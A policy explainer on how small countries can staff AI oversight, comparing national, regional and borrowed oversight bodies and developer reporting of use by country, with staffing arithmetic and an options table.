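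Doctors know a medicine's approved purpose even when they prescribe it for something else, but a general-purpose chatbot may have no approved purpose. A clinic that uses one to choose treatments can't look up a foreign regulator's approval for that use, so someone local has to check how it performs on the clinic's own patients.

### National, shared or borrowed oversight

A country with few specialists can build its own oversight body, share one with its neighbours, rely on foreign assessments, or require developers to report how people use their products.

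Sharing saves most where the work is the same everywhere. Suppose 20 countries each need 40 specialists to test models, roughly the size of the EU's safety unit, and five inspectors to check local use. Working alone, they need 900 people. With a shared testing team, they need 140:

20 × (40 + 5) = 900

40 + (20 × 5) = 140

The EU already pools some oversight, with one office in Brussels for general-purpose models and national authorities for most AI systems. Sharing would also help countries get computing capacity. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank, which recommends regional cooperation to share the fixed costs of digital infrastructure. Evaluators would benefit too, because they need powerful computers to test even freely available models.

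The drawback of a shared regional body is that it can take years to set up. African governments adopted a treaty for a shared African Medicines Agency in February 2019, and the agency got its first director-general in June 2025, more than six years later. If a regional AI body took as long, it would arrive about four years after a two-year adoption lag had ended. Governments would also have to agree on where to put it, who pays for it, and whose languages it tests AI systems in first.

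A country could start relying on a foreign institute's reports much sooner, because it would need only an agreement to share them and a few people who can understand them. But the institute will test for the dangers that worry its own government, and it or the developer may refuse to share the most sensitive results.

#### Making developers report use by country

AI companies hold much of the information that regulators lack, but they publish only part of it. A law could require each large developer to report users, messages and business traffic for every country, along with broad categories of use such as health or finance. If medical conversations doubled in three months, for example, a health ministry could use that data to decide where to send inspectors.

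The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to publish their monthly user numbers in each member state. Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines. However, these numbers don't show how heavily people rely on the service, and they leave out companies that build OpenAI's models into their own software. Countries outside the EU don't get figures for their own residents.

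A small country may have too little market power to impose such a duty alone. The EU could ask for worldwide figures and pass them on, at little extra cost to developers that already produce them for their own use. The figures would still place VPN users in the wrong country and miss models that people run themselves.

| Option | Best for | Main limit | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| National body | Local testing, complaints, penalties | Scarce staff | Two to three years after a law |
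| Regional body | Testing models | Slow agreement between governments | Six years or more, on the medicines precedent |
| Reliance | Dangerous abilities of models | Little information on local use | Possibly months, if others share |
| Reporting by developers | Spotting growth in use | Misses downloaded models | Depends on a large market acting first |

No foreign body can hear a Boran patient's complaint or order a Boran hospital to stop using a faulty tool. It makes sense for a small country to rely on foreign findings about AI models and assign its own scarce staff to oversee the hospitals, banks and public offices that use them. A few inspectors at the existing health and banking regulators could begin that work while their governments are still negotiating over a regional body.
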